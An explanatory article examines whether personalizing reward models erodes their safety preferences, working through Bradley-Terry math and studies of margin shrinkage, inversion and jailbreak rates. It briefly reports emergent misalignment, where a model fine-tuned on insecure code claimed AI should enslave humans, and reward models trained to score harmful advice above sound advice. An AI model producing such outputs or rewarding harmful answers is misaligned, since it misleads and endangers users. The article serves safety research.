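# Do Personalized Reward Models Forget Safety Preferences?

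## What is a personalized reward model, and what could it forget?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should reflect how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use reward models to shape AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further, by having the policy write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward.

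A standard reward model pools many people's judgments into one score, which works badly when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. If the score always favors the majority's choice, 49% of users get the answer they like less. A personalized reward model avoids this by making its scores depend on the user or group it serves. Developers often build one through specialization, which means further training a general reward model on the preferences of one user, group or domain.

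The general model's training data typically include comparisons in which one answer helps with a crime, or asserts a falsehood, and the other does not. From these it learns to score harmless and honest answers above harmful and dishonest ones. These are its safety preferences, and the worry is that personalizing the model erodes them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss part of the "personalization tax".

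### How preference pairs become a number

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with a scalar head, a small layer with a single output. The model processes the prompt and the answer together, and its internal state at the last token is a vector h of several thousand numbers. The head has a vector w of the same length, and the reward is their dot product, r = w · h. Anything the network has learned about harm affects the reward only through this product.

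The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The margin is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability because the margins stay the same, so a reward of 7 can only be interpreted by comparing it with another reward.

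Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, where each pair's loss is −log σ(margin). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 at margin 2, 0.69 at margin 0, and 2.13 at margin −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way. Each pair's effect on the weight update is scaled by 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 at margin 0 but only 0.12 at margin 2, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further influence.

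Now suppose a new user supplies some pairs, and developers continue training on those alone. The loss has the same form as before, but the sum now runs over the new user's pairs and no longer includes the old safety pairs. Two reward models that give this user's pairs the same margins have the same loss, even if one rewards honesty and the other rewards lying.

Any change to the safety preferences is therefore a side effect, and it can be calculated in the simplest case, where only the head w changes. Let d be the internal state of the preferred answer in the user's pair minus that of the other answer, and let s be the same difference (safe minus harmful) for a safety pair. One training step on the user's pair adds a small multiple of d to w, which changes the safety pair's margin by the same multiple of d · s. If d and s are unrelated, d · s is near zero and the margin barely changes. If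 they point the same way, the margin grows.

If they point in opposing directions, the safety margin shrinks. Imagine a user who likes blunt, complete answers and dislikes hedging. An answer that fully complies with a dangerous request is blunt and complete, while a refusal contains hedging. Each training step towards this user's taste could then slightly reduce the safety margin, even though the user never expressed a view on anything dangerous. When training changes the earlier layers too, h itself changes and the side effects become much harder to predict. Only the starting point still helps preserve the older preferences, because a few small training steps may not move the model far from its safety-trained weights.

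Strictly, forgetting is the loss of learned behaviour caused by later training on something else. Neural networks are prone to it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes from new learning would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that even brief training on new data wiped out much of the old learning, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because new training moves the weights towards values that suit the new task, which is usually away from those that suited the old one. A shortage of capacity is not the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved.

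*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies this diagnosis to the safety of policies. After fine-tuning on harmless data (school mathematics, sentiment labels, code), LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests. Such a loss may not always mean that what the model learned was erased, though. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes true forgetting from "spurious" forgetting, in which performance drops but can be recovered efficiently.

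### Ways to personalize, and which weights they change

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts personalized reward models by whether the input or the parameters differ between users. Forgetting depends on a slightly different distinction, which is whether weights that already carry safety preferences keep changing. The answer can differ between when developers build the system from many users' preference pairs and when a new user joins.

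The most direct method is to tune a separate model for each user, which Dong and colleagues define as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on only that user's preference pairs. Training one user's model doesn't affect anyone else's, but it can erase safety preferences learned by the general model from which every copy starts. A variant that needs less compute keeps the original weights fixed and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weights that the system adds to them. The reward depends on the combined weights, so safe behaviour can still disappear, but switching the adapter off restores it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) builds each user's adapter as the product of two matrices, one shared by all users and one personal. Damage to the shared matrix could affect every user.

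In a second approach, developers put a user identifier, such as a number, before the text in the prompt and train one model on everyone's labelled pairs. A single set of weights then has to store all the users' tastes along with the safety preferences.

With a learned user embedding, a trainable vector replaces the label. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) build each user's embedding from a shared part and a personal offset, and suggest interpreting the shared part as common preferences on matters like factuality and safety. A new user gets only the shared part. Li and colleagues designed this method for policies and train the embeddings together with the underlying language model. Dong and colleagues tested a reward-model version, whose loss combines a term for the specific user with a term for a generic one. The generic term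 may be a safeguard, but it is trained on the same users' pairs, so it preserves only shared preferences about tone and length if those pairs cover nothing else.

Another family of methods infers a latent variable, a hidden vector that represents the user's tastes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which an encoder network reads a handful of the user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over that vector. The reward model then uses the vector to score answers. Training favors accurate prediction of the choices and penalizes distributions that differ greatly from a fixed starting distribution. This penalty constrains only the latent variable, so it does not keep the reward model close to its earlier judgments. After training, serving a new user takes only a pass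 through the encoder.

Weighted mixes of shared reward functions separate what is common from what is personal more fully. In *LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), a user's reward is a weighted average of several basis rewards, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The simplest version freezes the network and learns only a new final layer; another version also trains adapters in earlier layers. For a new user, LoRe fits only the weights. Barreto and colleagues likewise freeze a set of learned reward features and fit only their coefficients. Cai and colleagues add a training stage that finds a good starting point for the weights and also updates the basis functions.

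The limits on the weights matter for safety. If three basis functions give a safety pair margins of 1, 4 and 6, LoRe's rule keeps every user's margin between 1 and 6, so no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. If one of the functions instead gave −2, a user whose weight was mostly on that function would get a reward model that scores the harmful answer higher.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights go negative, so one user can like exactly what another dislikes. With a single basis function, its method predicted 89% of held-out choices by artificial users with opposed tastes, while LoRe stayed at chance. But with only one function, a negative weight reverses every ranking, whatever the pair is about. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits on real users. The underlying network never changed, so strictly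 speaking it forgot nothing. On the study's two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, removing the personal weights left accuracy unchanged within noise.

The last method involves no training and supplies examples or a profile as context. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model guess the reasons behind a user's past choices, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices by the same user, and writes a short persona from them. The persona and a few informative examples then go into the prompt of a language model that picks the better of two answers, whereas a scalar reward model gives a number. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 61.6% on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM, which covers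 value-laden topics.

| Method | While developers build the system | When a new user joins |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned model per user | Each user's copy, or its adapter, changes | A new copy or adapter trains on the user's pairs |
| User label in the prompt | Shared weights change | A new label needs more training to mean anything |
| Learned user embedding | Shared weights and embeddings change | No change; the user gets the generic embedding |
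| Latent variable | Encoder and reward model change | No change; the encoder infers the variable |
| Weighted mix | Basis functions change; earlier layers may stay frozen | Only the user's mixing weights change |
| Examples or profile as context | No change | No change |

A reward model can forget safety preferences in the strict sense only if personalization changes weights that already encode them or adds an adapter that alters those weights' effect. A personalized reward model built from a raw language model has no earlier safety preferences to forget, and it learns only those that the users' preference pairs happen to teach.

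Fixed weights do not guarantee safe scores, since context alone can change a model's behaviour. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants that store harmless memories about their users with the same assistants without them. In most categories of harm, attacks succeeded more often against the assistants with memory, and safety dropped most where the system retrieved detailed memories. These assistants were policies, not reward models, and forgetting is not needed to explain the result, because the trained weights were the same and the input had changed.

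### Smaller margins, wrong rankings and inversion

For a safety pair, the margin is the safe answer's reward minus the harmful answer's. Damage can mean that these margins shrink while the rankings stay the same, that the reward model ranks more pairs incorrectly, or that it usually scores harmful answers above safe ones, which is called inversion.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows all of these in one reward model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama from the Skywork series. Puri and Prakash tested the model on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice. The original model ranked every pair correctly, with an average margin of 37.1. They then trained a copy on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, all sound, with the politer answer labelled as preferred. The copy's average margin on the safety test fell to 3.0, and it ranked 9.5% of the pairs wrongly. They trained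 other copies on 1,000 pairs in which the *harmful* advice was labelled as preferred. These copies inverted, with average margins of −2.6 and −3.6, and ranked 88% and 98% of the pairs wrongly.

A smaller margin can matter even where the ranking survives, because a reward combines safety with every other quality the model scores. If a charming tone adds 5 points, a safe answer with a 37-point lead still beats a charming harmful one, but a safe answer with a 3-point lead loses. Margins should be compared with their spread, because rewards have no fixed unit, and dividing all of a model's scores by ten would shrink its margins without changing its priorities. In Puri and Prakash's politeness copy, the spread shrank less than the average margin, which fell from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the margins followed a bell curve, an average of 1.3 standard deviations would put about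 9% of pairs below zero, close to the 9.5% they counted. The wrong rankings here therefore seem to be the pairs that the same overall shrinkage pushed below zero.

If a reward model gets half its safety pairs wrong, a policy trained on it receives no consistent push towards or away from harm, whereas an inverted reward model pushes the policy towards harm. In this experiment, training on harmful labels caused inversion, but training on the politeness data did not.

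### When a changed ranking is not damage

A personalized reward model is meant to rank some answers differently from the general one. A nurse may want exact doses and blunt complication rates, while a worried patient wants a gentle overview. If both answers are accurate and safe, the model should rank them in opposite orders for the two people.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test set around such cases in *Personalized RewardBench*. For each question, they generated one answer that meets the user's own criteria and another that deliberately misses them, aiming for high general quality in both. Human raters gave both groups average factuality scores above 4.5 out of 5, but scored personal fit at about 4.9 for the answers that met the criteria and 1.5 for those that missed them. The test set separates personal fit from general quality well but not perfectly, because the answers that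 missed the criteria also scored about half a point lower on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Erosion is therefore a worse score on pairs where one answer is harmful or dishonest *for this user as well*. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that assuming everyone shares one preference may be reasonable for factuality and safety but is undesirable for style. The distinction is less clear when harm depends on who is asking. A table of lethal doses may suit the nurse but endanger someone in a crisis, so a fair safety pair has to specify the user's circumstances as well as the answers. The distinction is also less clear on subjects where people disagree about what counts as harm.

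Training a reward model on a harmless preference can still weaken its preference for safe advice on other topics. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, training on a preference for politer medical answers reduced the margins between sound and harmful advice on finance, law and home repairs.

### Three families of remedy

Researchers try to reduce catastrophic forgetting with replay, regularization and separate parameters. According to *SuRe* (2025), all three methods were used in computer vision and reinforcement learning before they were applied to language models.

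Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so the total loss is the loss on the new data plus a loss on the replayed data. For a reward model, that means training on safety pairs alongside the user's pairs. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a fairly small amount of old data can be enough, because keeping a skill is usually easier than acquiring it. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a replayed pair has little effect until its margin becomes small, so replay should preserve rankings better than it preserves wide margins.

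Regularization adds a penalty for differing from the earlier model. One version penalizes changes to the weights, most heavily for those that seem important to the old task. Another penalizes changes to the outputs on a chosen set of inputs, for instance by training the new model to reproduce the old model's rewards on safety pairs, which is a form of distillation. With either version, a model held too close to the earlier one has trouble learning what the user wants.

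One way to limit forgetting is to use separate weights for different tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that using a whole network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, but the system needs to be given the task's identity. A personalized reward model is normally given the user's identity, but it would have to infer from the text whether a prompt calls for the safety weights or the personal ones.

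## Does fitting one user's preferences lower a reward model's safety scores?

Dong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took a reward model that had already learned to judge safety and reasoning, tuned copies of it on individual users' preferences, and compared the copies with the original on RewardBench. RewardBench is a public test set in which every prompt has a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the percentage of prompts for which it gives the better answer the higher reward, with separate scores for safety, reasoning and chat.

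The users came from three datasets. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, none of which concerns harm. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as users, and each user's preferred answer is the one its reward model scores higher. Only Reddit TL;DR has real people, five annotators who compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

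The original model ranked 92% of the safety pairs correctly. After tuning on single users' preferences, it scored 93% for TL;DR, 88% for Personal-LLM and 82% for P-SOUPS. On P-SOUPS, its error rate on the safety pairs more than doubled, from 8% to 18%. The decline occurred even though Dong and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters and kept the original weights fixed.

Dong and colleagues report a safety loss of "up to 20%" in their abstract, but the largest safety loss in their detailed scores for single-user models is 10 points. The only 20-point loss is in ordinary chat, where the P-SOUPS models fell from 96% to 76%. Reasoning fell from 84% to 77% on P-SOUPS but only to 83% on Personal-LLM.

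Safety scores fell further in models that were not tuned to individuals. Dong and colleagues also scored a pooled model, trained on all users' preferences without identifying the users, and a single model given a user label in the prompt. The table shows each model's safety score, with its accuracy at predicting users' choices in brackets.

| Reward model | TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
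| Before tuning | 92% (65%) | 92% (62%) | 92% (51%) |
| One model per user | 93% (65%) | 88% (77%) | 82% (66%) |
| One model with user labels | 93% (66%) | 83% (72%) | 70% (50%) |
| One pooled model, not personalized | 87% (63%) | 83% (73%) | 70% (49%) |

On all three datasets, safety scores fell more for the pooled model than for the single-user models. "Personalization tax" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what Dong and colleagues measured. The drop seems to come from further training on these preferences, whether or not the resulting model fits any one user, and giving each user a separate model reduced it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a pooled model uses everyone's pairs and may also have had more training.

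The pooled P-SOUPS model is the strangest case. It predicted users' choices no better than a coin toss, so it learned nothing useful about them, and yet it lost 22 points on safety. Contradictory labels could explain this. Suppose half the users prefer a detailed answer and half prefer a brief one. If m is the detailed answer's reward minus the brief one's, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

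which is lowest at m = 0. Training then pushes the model to stop distinguishing the two answers. If it relies on some of the same internal features to tell safe answers from harmful ones, the safety margins shrink as well. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but P-SOUPS has the right kind of labels for it. Even the majority's choice matches any given user on only 51% to 59% of the pairs.

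### Is disagreement between users the cause?

Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what they call the room for personalization. This is the gap between how well a single shared model can predict everyone's choices and how consistent each person's choices are. If users mostly agree, the gap is small and tuning can do little to improve the predictions. Tuning can help more when users disagree a lot, but the model also loses more of its general abilities.

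One measure of disagreement in a dataset is its share of highly contested pairs, those on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. The share is 98% in P-SOUPS, 27% in TL;DR and 16% in Personal-LLM. Less disagreement on this measure did not always mean a smaller loss of safety. Single-user models lost 4 points of safety when tuned on Personal-LLM but none when tuned on TL;DR.

The explanation fits the safety losses better if disagreement is measured more loosely, as the share of pairs on which *any* user disagrees with the others. That share is 100% for P-SOUPS, 87% for Personal-LLM and 49% for TL;DR, the same order as the safety losses. The 30% threshold also has uneven effects in small groups. When all users have judged a pair, three of the eight in Personal-LLM must dissent for it to count as highly contested, but only two of the five in TL;DR. One dissenter is therefore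 never enough in either dataset, even though one Personal-LLM user agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. In TL;DR, every annotator agrees with the majority on at least 81%.

Still, three datasets are weak evidence of a trend. A measure unrelated to safety would put them in the right order by chance one time in six. The datasets also differ in subject matter, size (from 53,000 to 333,000 samples) and whether people or machines labeled them.

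Disagreement among users also can't directly cause the safety losses, because each model is tuned on only one user's labels. At most, disagreement is a sign that some users' preferences are far from what the original reward model had learned. The bracketed figures in the table measure that distance more directly. Before any tuning, the original model predicted 65% of choices in TL;DR, 62% in Personal-LLM and 51% in P-SOUPS. This order also fits the safety losses, though the same objection about three datasets applies.

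A better check would compare users within one dataset. If distance from the original model's preferences causes the loss, the model tuned on the user who frequently dissents in Personal-LLM should show a larger drop in safety score than the models tuned on the other seven users. Dong and colleagues report only one safety score per method and dataset, so their results can't be used to test this.

The TL;DR result is also weak evidence that successfully fitting a user's preferences would be harmless. The single-user models kept their safety scores, but they predicted the annotators' choices no better than the original model did (65% before and after), so the tuning had taught them nothing measurable about their users.

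### How far the result extends

The safety losses in single-user models all come from the two synthetic datasets. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, unlike real people, and the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS are deliberate. On the one dataset with human labels, only the pooled model's safety score fell, by 5 points. This study doesn't show whether tuning on one real person's preferences does similar damage.

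The amount of data is also unrealistic. In their main comparison of methods, Dong and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, far more comparisons than most people would ever make. They also tried something closer to ordinary use, training the pooled Personal-LLM model for one pass on 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new user. Its accuracy for that user was 71% to 73%, slightly below the 74% it had without the extra training. They don't report safety scores for these models, so we can't tell from the study whether a few dozen pairs are enough to lower them.

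The study compares eight methods, including learned user embeddings and latent variables, but its RewardBench safety scores for tuned models cover only the three methods in the table. The embedding method predicted users' choices best, beating single-user models by up to 6%. It has no safety score, so whether its generic-user term protects safety is untested.

The study's reward models were based on LLaMA-2-7B, which dates from 2023, and newer and larger models may retain their safety preferences better or worse. The scores also come without error ranges, so the one-point rise on TL;DR is best read as no change. RewardBench's safety section contains dangerous requests, where the model should favor a refusal, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it should favor a helpful answer. Because a single percentage covers both, a lower score could mean that the model favors harmful answers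 more often, needless refusals more often, or both.

### Tuning on one quality at a time

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem without individual users. They further tuned reward models on one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, and measured how the others changed. This resembles personalizing a model for someone who cares about one quality above all.

They began with a reward model trained on a whole preference dataset and divided the dataset by quality. For each quality they made a copy of the model, trained the copy further on that quality's pairs alone, and tested it on all the rest. They then summarized the losses in a measure called Alignment Dimension Conflict. For a dataset with n qualities, let u(s) be the original model's accuracy on quality s, and let u(i, s) be the accuracy on s after further training on quality i. The measure is the average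 over all i of

1/(n − 1) × Σ min(0, u(i, s) − u(s))²,

where the sum runs over every quality s other than i. Gains count as zero, so an improvement on one quality can't cancel a loss on another. Suppose a dataset has four qualities, and training on helpfulness costs 6 points on honesty, adds 2 on truthfulness and leaves instruction-following unchanged. That copy contributes 36/3 = 12. Squaring makes one large loss count for more than several small ones.

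Anthropic HH, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 85 on this measure. UltraFeedback, which covers helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, scored 67. Wu and colleagues built their own dataset, Hummer, to reduce the conflict. They had GPT-4 suggest qualities that distinguish the answers in UltraFeedback, merge those that overlapped, and assign each pair to the quality on which its two answers differed most. The six remaining qualities were accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. A reward model trained on Hummer scored 14, or 11 if training drew more pairs from whichever qualities the model was worst at.

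To test safety, Wu and colleagues used prompts written to trick a model into harmful behavior, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The "jailbreak rate" is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. It began at about 46% for every dataset and then changed as follows:

| Dataset | Quality used for further training | Change in jailbreak rate (points) |
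|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Helpfulness | +6.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Harmlessness | −22.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | +8.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | +3.5 |
| Hummer | Accuracy | +3.6 |
| Hummer | Empathy | −11.7 |

Wu and colleagues report the rise for instruction-following as 8.5 points in their table but 10.4% in their text. With either figure, the UltraFeedback model went from slightly favoring the safe answers to slightly favoring the harmful ones. This makes sense because the harmful answer to a trick prompt is often the one that follows the instructions.

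More surprisingly, training on empathy, which isn't a safety category, cut the jailbreak rate by more than 10 percentage points. Training on truthfulness, which sounds closer to safety, made the model worse on these prompts.

These reward models barely preferred the safe answers at the start, at a rate of 46%, so they had little safety preference to forget. The results are therefore better evidence of which direction each kind of training pushes a model than of whether that training can erase a strong safety preference.

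Wu and colleagues conclude that datasets with less internal conflict make further tuning safer. The largest rise for a Hummer model was 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for UltraFeedback. But instruction-following caused the 8.5-point rise, and it isn't one of the six Hummer qualities. Hummer's smaller rise could come from leaving out that quality rather than from reducing conflict in general.

Fine-tuning a policy on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its harmfulness rate by about 12 percentage points without any specialization of the reward model. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score on a five-point scale. When the policies' reward models had also been trained further on a single quality, the rate rose by an average of another 1.7 points for Anthropic HH, 1.4 for UltraFeedback and 0.4 for Hummer.

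Most of the damage to the policies therefore came from their own fine-tuning, and the specialized reward models added a little more. Without error ranges, differences of about a point are hard to interpret. The two safety tests also sometimes give conflicting results. Training the Hummer reward model on tone lowered its jailbreak rate by 3.2 points, but the harmfulness of the matching policy rose by 1.2 points, the largest increase among the six qualities. Training on empathy improved both scores, by 11.7 points for the reward model and 0.6 for the policy.

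### Do newer personalized reward models come with safety scores?

A simple follow-up to these experiments would be to score each new personalized reward model on safety pairs before and after personalization. Four works from 2025 and 2026 focus instead on how well a reward model predicts personal preferences, and one of them discusses the safety risk.

Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a good starting point for each user's mixing weights. They tested it on PRISM, where the 1,287 users had an average of six conversations each, and on Reddit TL;DR. Both tests measure only how well the model predicts users' preferences. In a discussion of ethics, they describe a tension between individual preferences and shared limits, and acknowledge that their method does not enforce safety constraints. They suggest adding such constraints during training or combining the personalized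 reward with a shared safety model. They also warn that a reward model fitted to a few narrow judgments is easier for a policy to exploit.

Personalization's accuracy gains are modest. On PRISM, the best version of Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 64.4% for a model trained on the same kind of data without personalization. On TL;DR, with 100 examples per user, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. Gains of one or two points would not justify a safety loss as large as the one Dong and colleagues found on P-SOUPS.

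Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, neither test safety nor discuss the risk of forgetting it. Their reward model is a language model that reads a sample of the user's writing, reasons about its style, and scores two candidate answers. They describe personalization as a second stage after training on shared values such as harmlessness, which is the order in which forgetting can occur. But they test only whether the model recognizes an author's style in news articles, emails, essays and similar texts. The larger, seven-billion-parameter version gets this right 92% to 95% of the time.

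The main concern with PersRM-R1 may be the criteria used to create its training examples, rather than forgetting. The prompt for creating those examples lists style, tone, fluency, and relevance to the user's preferences and experiences. It doesn't list harm, although it allows other criteria. The model could therefore give a high score to a harmful answer in the right style, even if it can still detect the harm.

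Personalized RewardBench, a test set by Ma and colleagues, can't detect this kind of safety loss. Neither answer in a pair is meant to be harmful, so a reward model could lose all its safety preferences and still get the same score.

Ma and colleagues tuned several kinds of personalized reward model, all built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Depending on the method and topic, these chose the answer that suited the user 49% to 68% of the time. A general Skywork reward model of the same size, with no personal tuning, did so 67% to 72% of the time. The two groups of models were trained differently from the start, so the gap doesn't measure forgetting. It does show that a model tuned on one set of users' preferences may be no better than a general model at choosing answers that suit the user elsewhere.

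The last of the four, P-GenRM, writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it grades the answers. The abstract and introduction of *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) report results only on personalization benchmarks, with an average improvement of 2.31%. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for ranking the answers correctly and for covering the user's stated preferences, with no separate term for safety. Training also penalizes moving too far from a reference model, as it does for PersRM-R1, and this might preserve some safety preferences by accident. Running the models on a fixed set of safety pairs before and after tuning would show whether it does, without additional training.

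## What changes inside a reward model tuned on a harmless preference?

Puri and Prakash ran this kind of before-and-after test on two reward models and also measured how the models' internal states changed. Their experiment mentioned earlier, which labeled the politer of two sound medical answers as preferred, is the closest match so far to harmless personalization.

The politeness data served as a control in a study of emergent misalignment, the effect where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.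 Copies trained on secure code showed no similar behavior. Puri and Prakash wanted to know whether reward models react the same way to harmful preference pairs, so they also needed a copy trained identically on harmless ones.

Both reward models come from Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other from Qwen3-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training the series on 26 million curated preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

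In one of the control pairs, a user gets headaches every afternoon at work. Both answers recommend drinking water, taking breaks and seeing a doctor if the headaches persist. The preferred answer also thanks the user and sympathizes, while the other names caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. Before training, the reward model showed little preference either way and scored the politer answer higher in 40% of pairs.

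Puri and Prakash added a LoRA adapter and made one pass through the 1,000 pairs, which took only 63 weight updates. The 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice in their test cover eight areas, including medicine, law, sports and relationships. The harmful answers are calm, plausible and about as long as the sound ones. One language model wrote the training pairs and a different one wrote the test pairs, so a reward model couldn't do well on the test just by recognizing the style of the training pairs.

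### What the politeness training cost

The table shows how often the harmful answer got the higher reward, with the average margin (sound minus harmful) in brackets.

| Training | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (37.1) | 0% (20.7) |
| Politeness, LoRA | 9.5% (3.0) | 7.3% (3.1) |
| Politeness, all weights | 19.4% (1.4) | not run |
| Harmful medical advice, LoRA | 87.6% (−2.6) | 91.5% (−2.7) |
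| Harmful financial advice, LoRA | 97.6% (−3.6) | 95.7% (−2.9) |
| Harmful medical advice, all weights | 92.6% (−2.9) | not run |

The politeness copies erred most on topics close to their training data. The Llama copy ranked 22% of the medical pairs wrongly, compared with 13% in law, 3% in finance and 2% in relationships. When Puri and Prakash updated all the weights instead of an adapter, the medical figure rose to 40%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, even though the extra training had included only sound medical advice.

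The same copies made almost no errors on broad, open-ended questions. Puri and Prakash wrote 800 pairs of answers to eight questions from Betley and colleagues, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The original Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 0.5% of these pairs. The politeness copy tuned with LoRA did so in 0.1%, and the copy with all weights updated never did. The average margin still fell from 31.8 in the original to 6.6 in the LoRA copy and 4.5 in the copy with all weights updated.

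Comparing the margins with their spread helps to distinguish a uniform change of scale, which doesn't reduce accuracy, from real damage. On the open-ended questions, the Llama copy's average margin fell by a factor of 4.8 and the standard deviation by a factor of 5.4, so the average margin grew slightly relative to the spread. On the advice pairs, the standard deviation fell by a similar factor, 5.9, but the average margin fell by a factor of 12.

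If politeness training had only rescaled the advice margins, they would have averaged about 6.3. They averaged 3.0, roughly half that. For the Qwen copy, the expected average was 6.2 and the observed average was 3.1. For the Llama copy with all weights updated, the averages were 4.6 and 1.4. On this reading, politeness training shrank the reward scale everywhere and also weakened the preference for sound advice in particular, and only the weaker preference produced errors.

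Rewards on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark that Dong and colleagues used, are consistent with a general change of scale. On every subject from mathematics to safety, the rewards from every adapter-trained Llama copy, including the politeness copy, were three to six times less spread out than the original's. Puri and Prakash report RewardBench 2 accuracy only for the copies trained on harmful advice, so it isn't known whether the politeness copy would have lost points on a standard safety test.

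The error rate was 9.5% with LoRA and 19.4% with full fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence for adapters. It comes from one pair of reward model runs, and one may have used a more aggressive learning rate than the other. Puri and Prakash do not state the rate they used for full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2, a language model, and found that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also learns less and forgets less, as LoRA does. When the comparison covered a range of learning rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned version that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

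### From angles to rewards

The reward w · h, the dot product of the head's vector and the last token's internal state, also equals the product of two lengths and a cosine:

r = |w| × |h| × cos α,

where |w| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and α is the angle between them. At 90° the cosine is zero, so the reward is zero. A smaller angle gives a positive reward and a larger one gives a negative reward.

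Puri and Prakash averaged the internal states of all the sound answers in their test and did the same for the harmful ones. In the original Llama model, |w| is 0.992. The average sound state has length 145.2 and a cosine of 0.2090 with w, and the average harmful state has length 144.4 and a cosine of −0.0487. The average rewards are therefore

sound: 0.992 × 145.2 × 0.2090 ≈ 30.1

harmful: 0.992 × 144.4 × (−0.0487) ≈ −7.0

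and the margin is 30.1 − (−7.0) ≈ 37.1, which matches the measured value. After politeness training the lengths are almost the same, but the cosines have changed:

sound: 0.990 × 145.4 × 0.0010 ≈ 0.1

harmful: 0.990 × 145.5 × (−0.0198) ≈ −2.9

The margin is now about 3.0. The next table gives the same quantities as angles, and adds the two copies trained on harmful advice.

| Llama reward model | Angle of sound answers | Angle of harmful answers | Average rewards (sound, harmful) |
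|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1, −7.0 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1, −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0, 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8, 2.8 |

The politeness copy's margin shrank mainly because it stopped giving sound answers high scores. Their average reward fell by 30 points, while the harmful answers gained only 4.

Training could change the head, w, but w rotated by less than half a degree in every copy. In the simple case described earlier, where only the head changes, a new preference interferes with an old one by tilting w. Here nearly all the change happened in the layers below, which produced different internal states for the same text. Personalization methods that freeze those layers and fit only a user's weights could still shrink a safety margin, but not by changing these internal states.

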